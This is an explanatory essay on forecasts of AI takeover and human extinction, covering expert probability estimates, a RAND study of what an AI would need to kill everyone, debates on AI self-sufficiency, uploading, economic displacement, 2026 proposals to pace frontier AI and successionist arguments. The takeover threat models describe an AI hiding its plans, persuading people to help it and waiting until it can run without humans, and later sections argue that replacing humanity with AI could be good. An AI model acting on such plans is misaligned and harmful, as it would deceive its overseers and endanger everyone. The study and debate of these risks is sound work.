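Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that an AI that cared slightly about humans could easily do so in the wrong way. In another part of the supplement, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they imagine an AI system that gives a billionth of the universe to "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish without safeguards, so that humanity ends the first time somebody wishes for that. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or count all animals nearly equally and build a paradise for nematode worms. It might also digitize everyone's brain and leave the copies alone in a simulation, where the first to master it could become permanent dictators.

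These are good reasons to expect a bad future, but weaker reasons to expect extinction. People stuck with the values of the 2020s would still be alive, and so would people whom an AI system had edited to suit its tastes. Only the careless wishes, the digitized brains and probably the nematodes end with no biological humans. Yudkowsky and Soares offer all these examples as illustrations, and they expect that AI systems won't care about people even this much. Their extinction claim therefore depends on AI systems lacking concern for people, and the difficulty of getting that concern exactly right does little to support the claim.

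Yudkowsky and Soares's evidence for that absence isn't conclusive either. The comparison with 41 stones shows that even an easy act needs a motive, but AI developers train their systems on an enormous amount of human writing and then train them to be useful to people, which might give the systems one. Yudkowsky and Soares would "mostly guess" that AI systems won't pick up preferences from whatever they encounter, because this tendency looks to them like a human quirk, which may come from peer pressure and tribal ancestry.

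MIRI also argues, in a passage that *The problem* (2025) reproduces, that most goals a superintelligence could have would lead to a world incompatible with human life. That may well be true across the full range of possible goals, but training doesn't choose among them at random. MIRI replies that training shapes behaviour and can leave a system with goals quite different from those its behaviour suggests. For example, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet they ended up wanting sweet and fatty food even when it makes them ill.

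The analogy with human evolution is a strong argument against expecting AI systems to want exactly what their developers intended. It is less clear that the analogy supports expecting extinction, because a taste for sugar is a distorted remnant of a drive that once helped people find good food. If AI systems had a similarly distorted concern for people, they might give them a very strange life, perhaps a terrible one, without killing them all.

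### Who counts as dead

Greenblatt's 25% is his estimate of the chance that a takeover would leave no humans alive within 300 years. This differs from biological extinction as defined here, so multiplying his 25% by a 20% chance of takeover before 2100 doesn't give the chance of extinction before 2100.

His definition of death is also unusual. An upload doesn't count as a death if the person consented to it or would accept it on reflection, so if the species ended because everyone accepted being uploaded, he wouldn't count that as extinction. But he does count changing people without their informed consent, if they would consider the change as bad as dying or if it made them extremely different people. One of his examples is an AI system that rewires everyone's brain to approve of it. He would call that extinction, even though eight billion members of *Homo sapiens* could still be alive.

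Uploads could easily make the larger difference. Greenblatt estimates that keeping people alive only as uploads might take around a trillionth of future resources, perhaps a thousandth of what preserving Earth would take. AI systems with just enough concern to spare people would then have a reason to keep them only as uploads. If they often did, and people accepted the result, the chance that no biological humans remain could be much higher than 25%.

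Greenblatt thinks people should act much the same whether a takeover has a 10% or a 90% chance of ending in extinction, because humanity would be disempowered in either case and the future would probably be far worse. That is hard to dispute for someone trying to prevent a takeover. But he also notes that failed takeover attempts could kill many people, and that some precautions could reduce those deaths without preventing takeover in the long run. Someone deciding whether to fund such precautions would need to know how many lives they could save.

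### Christiano's 2023 figures

In 2023 Paul Christiano gave separate probabilities for an AI takeover, for an irreversibly damaged future, and for most humans dying within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. He has since given higher figures for takeover within a few years, so the 2023 estimates are now of historical interest, but few people have distinguished the three outcomes so clearly.

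| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% |
| Most humans die because of a takeover | 11% |
| Most humans die for other reasons | 9% |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future in some other way | 15% |
| Any irreversible damage to the future | 46% |

The last figure is the sum of 22%, 9% and 15%. It includes every takeover, even those in which most people live. The 11% isn't added separately because those deaths are already part of the 22%. The 15% covers outcomes such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments that nobody can undo.

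*Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* shows that Christiano's 22% chance of takeover had two parts. He gave 15% to takeover by AI systems that humans build, and 7% to a later takeover by smarter systems that AI had built. Some of those later takeovers might happen after the ten years were over. If all the deaths came from the first kind, a takeover of that kind would have an 11 in 15 chance, or about 73%, of killing most people. Dividing the 11% by the full 22% gives only 50%.

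The second part of the formula matters because most people could die even without a takeover, for example in a more destructive war or through terrorism. Christiano considered no takeover 78% likely, so his 9% implies that the probability of most people dying in that case is 9 divided by 78, or about 11.5%. That is far lower than the 50% if there is a takeover, but he considered no takeover so much more likely that it contributed nearly as much to the total.

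None of this is an estimate of extinction. Christiano introduced the 9% as the chance that *most* humans die, though he later labelled it extinction when he added up the 46%.

### Why the end of civilization isn't enough

A catastrophe could destroy every government and most of the world's population without causing extinction. *Extinction of the human species*, a scholarly review, notes that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in all the environments where people live, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or have children. People would also have to be unable to understand the threat and respond to it adequately.

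In 2025, a team at RAND, a research organization known for its work on nuclear strategy, studied whether AI could kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, described it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. The team initially hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too numerous, adaptable and widely dispersed. It then considered how AI might exploit nuclear war, disease and climate change, and concluded that extinction would be very hard to cause but not impossible, and that nuclear weapons probably couldn't cause it.

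Vermeer's team thought an AI system would need four things to cause human extinction. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective, control the physical systems that create the threat, and persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing. It would also have to keep operating without people, because killing the last survivors would take further action after society had started to collapse.

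Whether these conditions apply depends on what the AI systems are doing. Vermeer's team asked whether a system that set out to exterminate people could succeed. The industrial route that worries both Greenblatt and MIRI needs no such objective, because people could die as a side effect. A system that had already taken over the world might also not need to hide. The RAND findings are therefore better evidence about how hard it would be for AI to cause extinction from a position of weakness than about what would happen after a takeover.

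*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, which raises awareness of such risks, argues that people who have lost control would probably never regain it, so an AI system could carry out its plans as slowly as it liked. People in remote places are well protected against a single disaster because they can wait until it is over and rebuild, but much less so against something that remains in power and can come back for them a century later.

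*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examines this kind of argument one step at a time without estimating its probability. In a typical version, something goes wrong with an AI system, the harm spreads, nobody manages to stop it, civilization suffers a catastrophe, and people then fail to survive or recover. Evidence for one step doesn't establish the next. For instance, an AI system that can crash the world economy may not be able to reach every remote village. The paper also distinguishes a population that can no longer have children from one that has already died out, because technology might still save the first.

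Dividing an argument into steps can make its conclusion look less likely than it is. Suppose there is a 20% chance that attempts to stop an AI system fail, and a 20% chance that people then fail to survive. Multiplying the two gives 4%. But a system that defeated every attempt to stop it is probably also good at preventing recovery. If people fail to survive in 90% of those cases, the combined chance is 18%. Sienicki and Sienicki recognize this problem and warn that the same institutions may be needed both to prevent a catastrophe and to survive it. After a takeover, these failures would be closely connected because the AI systems would control most of what people needed to recover.

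### Whether AI systems would still need people

AI systems run on computers that people build, power and repair. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), argue that a superintelligence would understand this and protect humanity, much as people have reason to protect the plants that produce their oxygen. It could not do without people until mining, shipping, power stations, chip factories and the rest of its supply chain were fully automated. They expect this to take a long time and think each major step would give people a chance to intervene.

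This is a strong reason to doubt that the AI systems of 2023 could have killed everyone and kept running. It is less reassuring about the future, because companies have a commercial interest in automating the same work, and an intelligence explosion could leave little time between the steps. One of the essay's examples also supports the opposite conclusion. Around 370 million years ago, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere, which may have helped to cause a mass extinction that killed about three-quarters of all species. Richards and colleagues use the example to show that extinction isn't a contest won by the more intelligent species. But the plants may have contributed to the extinction without hunting or competing with the species that died out, which makes them a fairly close parallel to industrial growth that makes Earth uninhabitable as a side effect.

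In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate when AI systems could keep running and expanding if every human died. Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, thinks AI systems will more likely than not reach this point within ten years. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

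Lee's main reason is that physical work takes longer to automate than people expect. A delivery robot that seemed ready six years ago still isn't everywhere, and a humanoid robot that breaks down every week can't replace a person who works for decades. Much of the knowledge needed to run a chip factory also exists only in the heads of its staff. He thinks that if they all vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, even with the textbooks and machines intact. Cotra replies that companies have a reason to train AI systems on this knowledge because it is valuable. She also expects future systems to learn unfamiliar jobs by reading, experimenting and making mistakes.

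The disagreement affects forecasts with short deadlines. Cotra thinks AI systems would have to be self-sufficient to carry out a full extinction. If that is right, the chance that they do so within ten years can't be higher than the chance that they become self-sufficient in that time. Lee puts the chance of self-sufficiency below 10% even over 20 years, so someone who agreed with both of them couldn't share Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade, unless most of it came from other causes. A system with the goal of continuing to run would have a good reason to wait until it was self-sufficient, but a reckless one might kill everyone and then stop working itself, and people might use AI to destroy themselves.

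AI systems that still needed people might also need only a small fraction of them. Cotra asked whether a thousand people doing unskilled work could sustain a population of AI systems if they wore head cameras and the AI gave them instructions through earpieces. She thought it plausible that if millions of robots did most of the physical work, only thousands of people would be needed for the rest. That number could fall below the tournament's extinction threshold of 5,000, so forecasters might have to record an extinction while AI systems still depended on human labor. Lee thought it would take tens of millions of people, because someone has to be on site when a robot gets stuck, for example at a mine in Chile, but even that is only about 1% of the people alive today. He expected such an arrangement to become technically possible a decade or more before robots could do everything, though he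 doubted that the workers would accept it.

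## Whether people would take part in a very fast transformation

Everyone could survive the arrival of superintelligence and still have no part in what happens next. This worry is as old as the idea of an intelligence explosion, and the two writers who did most to spread that idea both discussed it.

### Good's last invention

In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), the statistician I. J. Good argued that progress would explode once people built a machine good enough to design a better one. People would hand all the problems of science and technology to machines and would no longer need to work. The result would be either utopia or "the extermination of the human race", depending on what the machines did. Good therefore expected people to lose their role in either case, and treated their survival as a separate matter.

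*The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) predicted that medicine would make giant strides every month, while human scientists "might have to take a back seat". Robots would take orders from people, but their "brains" would probably be inside a few main machines. Those machines could also give political and economic advice, which people would need partly because the robots had put them out of work. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

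Good's best-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines and start an intelligence explosion. The first one would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Human invention comes to an end even in this scenario, which was Good's hopeful one.

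Good's paper opened with the claim that human survival depended on building a superintelligent machine early. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Barrat found that Good had changed his mind by 1998. Good wrote in an autobiographical note that he suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction", and that international competition would make a machine takeover impossible to prevent.

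### Vinge on outcomes worse than extinction

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularized the word "singularity" with *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993). He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He argued that most animals adapt no faster than natural selection allows, while people can simulate possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations much faster still would outpace people in the same way. Vinge thought such a machine would not be a tool of humans, any more than humans are tools of rabbits.

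He listed the physical extinction of humanity as one possible result, but added that it "may not be the scariest possibility". To explain why, he pointed to the ways people treat animals. A world run by superhuman minds would still have uses for minds of roughly human ability, such as controlling a device or serving as part of a larger mind. Some might only process signals. Others might be very like people, but so devoted to one task that a person like that would be put in a mental hospital today. None of them would be flesh and blood, though they might be the closest thing left to what we now call human.

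Biological extinction is a poor measure of this outcome because a count of living *Homo sapiens* doesn't reflect how many such minds exist or whether they are content or miserable.

In Vinge's best case, humans would become their own successors, and the "stay-behinds" who chose not to change would be treated kindly. They might even appear to be the masters of godlike slaves. If that were only an appearance, they would believe they were in charge of a world they could not direct.

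Vinge had hoped that intelligence amplification, using computers to extend human minds instead of building separate ones, would be a safer route. He suggested better decision-making software, links between nerves and computers, and chess tournaments for teams of people and machines. Amplification would let people take part in the singularity, and he thought it would probably be easier than building AI from nothing. But he couldn't conclude that it was safer. One of his reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals would create a "rather sinister elite", and people have inherited a tendency to treat competition as deadly.

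People have since tested his chess suggestion at length. Garry Kasparov played the first prominent match between human-computer teams in 1998, and for some years a good team could beat a computer playing alone. Chess programs are now so strong that a human partner adds very little. Chess is a narrow game, and people may remain useful partners for longer in work that involves other people or physical objects. Still, the chess example suggests that amplification with outside tools may keep people involved only for a limited time, which could be short if change is rapid.

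### Four ways of taking part

Taking part can mean making the decisions, earning income, understanding what is happening, or changing oneself to keep up. These are easy to confuse because most adults today do at least a little of the first three.

Adults could live well through a very fast transformation without taking part in it, much as young children do in a household. A four-year-old makes no important decisions, earns nothing and has very little idea how the household works, but is usually well fed. A retired nurse in 2050, for example, might live on a pension that the state funds by taxing machine output. An AI doctor might have cured her arthritis, and she might truthfully say that she lives better than her mother did. She would vote, but every party would follow much the same AI advice because governments that ignored it had done badly. If she asked why her town had to move ten kilometres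 inland, she would get a friendly explanation that she couldn't check.

The child will grow up and take on all three roles, but the nurse can't take them on unless she alters her own mind enough to follow what the machines are doing, which is the fourth way of taking part.

People could also keep some of these roles and lose the others. The workers with earpieces whom Cotra imagined would earn a living and be hard to replace, but they would only follow instructions. A historian might understand the transformation fairly well but have no influence on it.

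Rapid change makes it especially hard for people to keep understanding and deciding what happens. Vinge imagined a mind that thinks a million times faster than the people guarding it. A manager who spent a minute considering each of its decisions would hold it up each time for the equivalent of nearly two years of its thinking, and one who didn't would be approving plans unread. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei makes a milder version of this point about governments, comparing political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree.

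### A falling share with no fall in income

Suppose that people's output stays at 1 for ever, while machine output starts at 0.1 and doubles every year. The human share of all output after *t* years is:

human share = 1 / (1 + 0.1 × 2^t)

| Years | Human output | Machine output | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 91% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.8 | 56% |
| 5 | 1 | 3.2 | 24% |
| 10 | 1 | 102.4 | 1% |
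| 20 | 1 | about 105,000 | 0.001% |

After ten years people produce about 1% of everything, but nobody has become poorer, because they still make as much as they did at the start. This assumes they can keep what they make and machines don't outbid them for land and energy. The population hasn't changed either, so a forecaster who counts only deaths would see no difference between the first row and the last.

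For the first three years, people still produce more than half of everything, so machines could easily be mistaken for just a growing industry. People's share then drops from 56% to 1% over the next seven years. The decline depends on the number of doublings, so if machine output doubled every month, people's share would fall to 1% in ten months.

The table shows who produces things, which may not be who gets the income. If people own 1% of the machines and collect the income from them, their total income after ten years is about 2, double what they earned from their own work alone. If they own all the machines, they receive 100% of income while doing 1% of the work. They would then take part as earners, at least as shareholders do, even if the machines made all the decisions.

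### Chalmers's four options

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers argued that people would have four options in a world with AI systems far more intelligent than themselves: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration.

Extinction is obviously bad for people. In isolation, people have little or no contact with the AI systems, perhaps because one side has moved into a virtual world. Chalmers thought many people would dislike this because they would be shutting themselves off from progress. Inferiority means sharing a world with the AI systems as lesser beings, which he thought might be unworkable because the systems would be so much faster. It could also make people's lives feel much less significant, though he found it more attractive if the systems cared above all about human happiness. He preferred integration, in which people become superintelligent themselves and live with the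 AI systems as equals.

A count of living humans is a poor measure of how good these options are. Isolation and inferiority leave the species intact. Integration could end it. Chalmers thought people would probably have to give up their biological core entirely to match the speed and capacity of machines. If everyone did so, a forecaster would record biological extinction under integration, the option Chalmers liked most, as well as under extinction, the one he liked least.

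In *Mind Uploading*, which reprints part of the earlier work, Chalmers (2014) considers how people might make the change. In destructive uploading, a machine freezes a brain, scans it layer by layer and builds a computer model of it. In gradual uploading, tiny devices learn to imitate neurons and replace them one at a time. Nondestructive uploading copies the brain and leaves the original intact.

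An upload might not be conscious. Chalmers thinks a good enough one would be, because he knows of no difference in principle between neurons and silicon that would make only neurons conscious. But even a conscious upload might not be the same person as the original, and Chalmers gives an argument on each side.

Suppose that Dave uploads nondestructively. The biological Dave still has his friends and his bank account, and it is natural to say that he is Dave and the upload is a copy. If the upload isn't Dave while the original is alive, it is hard to see how destroying the original could turn it into him. So destructive uploading seems to kill Dave and leave a digital twin.

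Suppose surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month with circuits that work in exactly the same way. After one month he is surely still Dave. If each small replacement preserves him, he is also still Dave after 100 months, when none of his biological brain remains. If survival instead comes in degrees and Dave slowly fades away, then the ordinary replacement of matter in people's brains might be slowly killing them too. Chalmers sees no difference in principle if the process takes hours instead of years, which makes it harder to explain why replacing the whole brain at once would be fatal.

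He finds the question very puzzling but leans towards optimism. He would hesitate before destructive uploading, but would happily upload gradually if the alternative was an increasingly slow biological life. Philosophers disagree about the similar case of a teleporter that destroys a person's body and rebuilds it from new matter. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that the person would survive, and 31% the view that the person would die.

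Uploading lets someone take part in the singularity only if that person survives the upload. If uploading is death, then when a woman uploads to keep up, someone else with her memories takes part instead. Asking the upload wouldn't settle the question, because it would sincerely report having survived in either case.

Another problem is that, in an intelligence explosion, AI systems might do most of the research that makes uploading possible. People would then get the means to catch up only after they had fallen behind, and only if whoever controlled the technology offered it to them. Chalmers suggests the AI systems might offer it because people had designed them to value human enhancement. In that case, people's chance of changing themselves would depend on decisions developers had made before the singularity.

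### Merging with machines, or living off them

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who has forecast a singularity in 2045 since at least 2005, expects people to keep up with AI by merging with it. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he predicts that tiny devices in the brain will connect people to computers in the cloud during the 2030s, expanding human intelligence a millionfold by 2045. On this view, it makes little sense to ask whether people or machines will run the world.

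The arithmetic of the output table also applies inside a merged mind. If the biological part of a person does one millionth of the thinking, its share is even smaller than people's share of the economy after 20 years. Whether the person is taking part depends on whether the rest of that mind is really them. Vinge similarly wondered what fellow-feeling a person's mind, after living and growing for thousands of years, could have with the soul it was originally.

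The economist Robin Hanson expects far fewer ordinary people to take part. *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a world in which uploads arrive before other AI can match people. Firms can copy a good worker as often as they like, so competition drives wages down to roughly the cost of running a copy. Biological humans can't compete at that wage. Most uploads would descend from perhaps a thousand or fewer exceptionally productive people, so only a tiny minority would experience integration.

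In Hanson's scenario, people who aren't uploads live at the edge of the economy, away from the dense, hot cities where the uploads work. Like retirees, they live off shares, land and other property. Hanson thinks the economy might double about every month, so even a modest investment would grow enormously. But people who had owned nothing except their ability to work would need charity or some kind of insurance.

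The whole era might last only a year or two, but it would feel far longer to the uploads, since Hanson expects a typical one to think about a thousand times as fast as a person. A retired human might live through an entire civilization's history within a year and hardly follow any of it.

### When AI would displace humans

In the 2023 follow-up to the forecasting tournament, participants gave the year they expected AI to become "the primary force that determines what happens in the future". Rosenberg and colleagues explain that AI's power over people would also have to match or exceed the power people held over other species in 2023. The worried group's median was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

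The two groups agreed much more closely about what AI would be able to do. The median probability that AI would outperform humans by 2100 at the mental side of more than 95% of economically relevant fields was 88% in the worried group and 90% among the sceptics. The typical sceptic therefore expected AI to be better than people at nearly all paid mental work for about 350 years before it displaced them. Rosenberg and colleagues listed this surprisingly long gap among the things they still wanted to explain. They also reported that the sceptics tended to start by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from what had happened to other animals, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents after people arrived.

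The forecasts date from spring 2023, and some participants would surely give different years now. The forecasts also concern only the power to decide what happens. By 2045, people could have lost that power and still receive high incomes from the machines they own.

The question also doesn't specify whether displacement would be bad. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that not all participants would necessarily see it that way. One reader of its summary asked whether the question covered people who defer to AI advisers that really represent their interests. If it does, displacement in 2045 could be a good outcome. People have had overwhelming power over both dodos, which they wiped out, and Labradors, which they care for, so the comparison with other species doesn't settle whether displacement would be bad.

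The same reader proposed asking when AI would exceed people in ability by as much as people exceed field mice. That would be a clearer question about capability, but a forecaster would learn even less from the answer about who was in charge or whether anyone minded.

### Physical bottlenecks and ownership

Some of the sceptics gave reasons to think people would stay involved. AI would need strong physical abilities as well as mental ones to have severe effects on the world. And even if it could do most mental work, a "long tail" of tasks might still require humans.

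A few such tasks could matter a great deal. Suppose that 1% of the work behind everything the economy makes is work only people can do, and that they can't do it any faster. Even if machines did the other 99% instantly and everyone moved into the remaining jobs, the economy could produce at most 100 times what people could make alone. In the output table, growth would stall just before the end of the tenth year. People would be scarce and probably very well paid, and they could bargain for a say in decisions because nothing could be finished without them.

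This reply is weak because the last 1% would be the most valuable work to automate. If machines took over half of it, the limit would rise to 200 times, and whoever did it first would make a fortune. So under this argument, people would have a role only while the bottleneck lasts, which could be decades for tasks that need skilled hands or a few months for tasks that need only better software. The jobs could also be bad, like those of the earpiece workers.

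Another reply is that people already own nearly everything and the law protects what they own. Hanson thinks uploads might leave human property alone because they would rely on the same courts and contracts to deal with one another, so taking everything from humans would make the uploads' own property less secure. This is plausible if uploads and humans share institutions, but less so if uploads build new ones that suit them better.

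Owners can also grow richer while their share of the economy slowly shrinks. Suppose people start with all the machines, and each time the economy doubles they lose 5% of their share to bad deals, fraud or changes in the law. After 20 doublings they would own about 36% of an economy a million times larger. They would have lost control of most of the economy but would be hundreds of thousands of times richer than before.

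The law does less to support the other ways of taking part. It could require a human signature on every major decision, but it couldn't make the signer understand the document. Ownership does little for people who own almost nothing, unless governments redistribute the income.

### Slowing down deliberately

People could also keep up by slowing the change. In June 2026 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described how the company's staff, who once drove every step of AI development, were delegating a growing share of it to AI systems. Its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025. The company thought AI systems might eventually build their own successors without people, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, but said this was "not inevitable".

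The following month, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It warned that AI capabilities might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", and that society might need the option to buy time. One count gave 1,171 signatories, and the programmer Simon Willison reported 1,324 in early August. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools that a slowdown would require, but didn't ask for an immediate slowdown. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also said developers might have to pace AI to give society time to "harden" around new capabilities.

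The prisoner's dilemma in that headline means that each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. Vinge used a similar argument in 1993 to conclude that nobody could prevent the singularity. He wrote that automation offers such large economic and military advantages that a ban just ensures someone else gets there first. The signatories accept much of this, but treat it as a problem to solve. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* explains that companies and countries would need a way to verify that everyone else was keeping to an agreement. Nobody has yet shown that such checks would work globally, so Vinge's objection stands for now, though it depends on incentives, which could change.

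In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown so that work on preventing risks could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei, 2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators who work inside AI companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the most advanced AI in general. Amodei still rejects a complete pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

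Under the speed limit, a company would wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it to improve later models. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment and may lengthen it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Earlier in November, the evaluation group METR had found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, so the process that Amodei wants to limit has already begun.

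A waiting period mainly helps people understand and decide. Researchers have some time to study an AI model before it shapes the next one, and can object if they find something wrong. But the time gained may be small. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers keep using the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Other models of progress could give different results, but 126 days is well short of the extra "year or two" that Amodei had said could greatly reduce the risk.

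The mathematician Olle Häggström is harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow down to 50 when the driver needed to stop. After seeing the 14-day figure, he changed the 50 to 85. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models would follow the start of runaway self-improvement. Six 14-day waits add up to 12 weeks, which is less time than many parliaments need to pass one law.

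For people who want to keep up, slower growth helps more than a single delay. In the output table, a one-off delay of 126 days means that people's share of output falls to 1% after about ten years and four months instead of ten years. If machine output doubled every two years instead of every year, that fall would take 20 years. People would have another decade to learn, vote, bargain and perhaps enhance themselves, though their share would still shrink.

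It also matters who sets the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself and points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race. A slowdown agreed among a few executives might give everyone more time to understand what was happening, but it would not give most people more say in what happens. A law could, at least in countries where voters can remove the legislators who wrote it.

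## The argument that biological survival does not matter in itself

Humans could go biologically extinct either by becoming superintelligent machines or by being wiped out, the two futures that Chalmers ranked furthest apart. Some philosophers hold that the survival of the species matters only as a means to other things. Humans are the only beings known to write novels or argue about justice, so losing the species today would mean losing all of that. But these philosophers think the end of *Homo sapiens* might not be a loss at all if other beings could carry on such activities.

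### The argument in steps

1. What matters about humanity's survival is a set of things such as conscious minds, welfare, relationships and achievement.
2. Nothing else about humanity's survival matters in itself.
3. These things do not depend on belonging to *Homo sapiens*.
4. Therefore, the end of the species is bad only if some of these things are lost.

It is fairly easy to accept that the things on the list don't depend on species. If the inhabitants of a distant planet fell in love, mourned their dead and composed music, it would be terrible for an asteroid to kill them all, even though no human died.

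The claim that nothing else matters is much harder to defend. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) gives it some support by comparing peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than that between peace and the smaller war, because only the larger war would end human history and everything good that might still be in it. If extinction is bad because of what it prevents, non-human heirs who carried on that history could prevent most of the loss. But extinction may also be bad for other reasons. A person could agree with Parfit and also think that humanity, like an old language, is worth keeping for its own sake.

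### Descendants who count as humanity

A modest version of the view only widens the meaning of "humanity". In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who helped start the study of existential risk, defined such a risk as one that threatens to bring "Earth-originating intelligent life" to an early end or permanently destroy its chances of developing well. Bostrom doubted that "the biological species concept tracks what we have reason to value". He wrote that it "need not be in any sense a catastrophe" if people evolved or modified themselves until they could no longer have children with today's people.

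Toby Ord takes a similar position in *The Precipice* (2020). If people give rise to new kinds of moral agents, he wants "humanity" to include them. He reasons that humans are the only beings known to respond to moral arguments, so they can "examine the world and decide to do what is best". If humanity failed, there might be nobody left to protect other animals or anything else of value.

Bostrom's wording stresses intelligence and Ord's stresses moral agency, so the same event can count differently under each. Suppose a superintelligence kills everyone and makes paperclips forever. It is intelligent and came from Earth, so if a machine can count as life, intelligent life has not gone extinct. Bostrom would still call this an existential catastrophe, because a galaxy full of paperclips is not a desirable development. On Ord's account, humanity has ended, because a system that ignores moral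 reasons isn't a moral agent.

Descent from humans also matters. If an asteroid killed everyone and raccoons evolved into a civilization 50 million years later, Earth would again have intelligent life, but Bostrom wrote in 2009 that the fate of such a substitute species "would not strictly be part of the future of humanity".

Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, describes the difficulty this creates. People who worry about AI need an idea of "us" broad enough to include distant descendants but narrow enough to exclude a dangerous AI. Bostrom and Ord draw this line mostly by asking whether our successors would make something good of the future, which is harder to check than whether they are human.

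The modest version does not imply that anyone should be replaced. A person can agree that great-grandchildren with gills would be part of humanity and still oppose building any AI that might displace people.

### Arguments for welcoming replacement

Supporters of a stronger version, often known as successionists, welcome replacement by AI. The roboticist Hans Moravec made an early and influential case for this view in *Mind Children* (1988). He described intelligent machines as the children of human minds, and expected them to outgrow people much as ordinary children outgrow their parents. He pointed out that people already inherit a great deal through culture rather than genes, and that machines could inherit the culture alone. The comparison with children is appealing, but most parents don't expect their children to displace them while they are still alive.

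Philosopher Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) gives the most explicit argument. He assumes that people will be able to build artificial minds with whatever morally relevant traits they choose, including minds that could fall in love or write novels full of self-doubt. He also assumes that designers could fairly easily leave out human faults such as cruelty, prejudice and the decay of old age.

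Shiller then asks what people owe to future generations. Suppose one generation can either burn fuel freely, leaving its descendants with lives worth 40 on some scale of well-being, or hold back, so that its descendants have lives worth 60. The choice will affect who meets whom, and so which children are born. The people with lives worth 40 would never have existed under the other policy, so burning the fuel hasn't made any of them worse off. Most people still think it would be wrong to burn the fuel, which suggests that the reason concerns levels of well-being rather than harm to particular individuals.

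Now suppose that biological children would have lives worth 60 and artificial children would have lives worth 90. Shiller argues that if it is wrong to choose lives worth 40 over lives worth 60 for a small benefit, it is hard to see why it would be acceptable to choose 60 over 90 to avoid a small sacrifice. One answer is that people must not make the future worse than it was going to be, but need not make it better. Shiller doubts that this answer works when the choice determines what the whole future will be like, because it may then be unclear how good the future was going to be.

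Limited resources strengthen Shiller's case. If the land and energy that support one human could support ten artificial beings, each with a life worth 90 instead of 60, total well-being would be 15 times as high. He concludes that "we should engineer the extinction of the human race". He rules out force and suicide, and imagines that people would raise artificial children instead of biological ones, or that each generation would be much smaller than the last. He says this would be the "good and decent thing" to do, but doesn't say that it is a duty.

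Shiller considers whether people could improve themselves instead, but he argues that human bodies are hard to fix, so starting from scratch would probably be easier. He adds that even perfected humans would need farmland. If hardship makes life deeper, he argues, designers could give artificial beings the right amount of it. He also points out that parents don't teach their children to be bad with money so that the children will appreciate being solvent later.

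Shiller makes a larger concession to people who value diversity, suggesting that humanity could keep "a token number of human beings" in small communities. *Homo sapiens* would then not be extinct, but he still wants people to give up most of the world's resources and nearly all of their future descendants. A forecaster who checked only whether any humans were alive would miss both losses.

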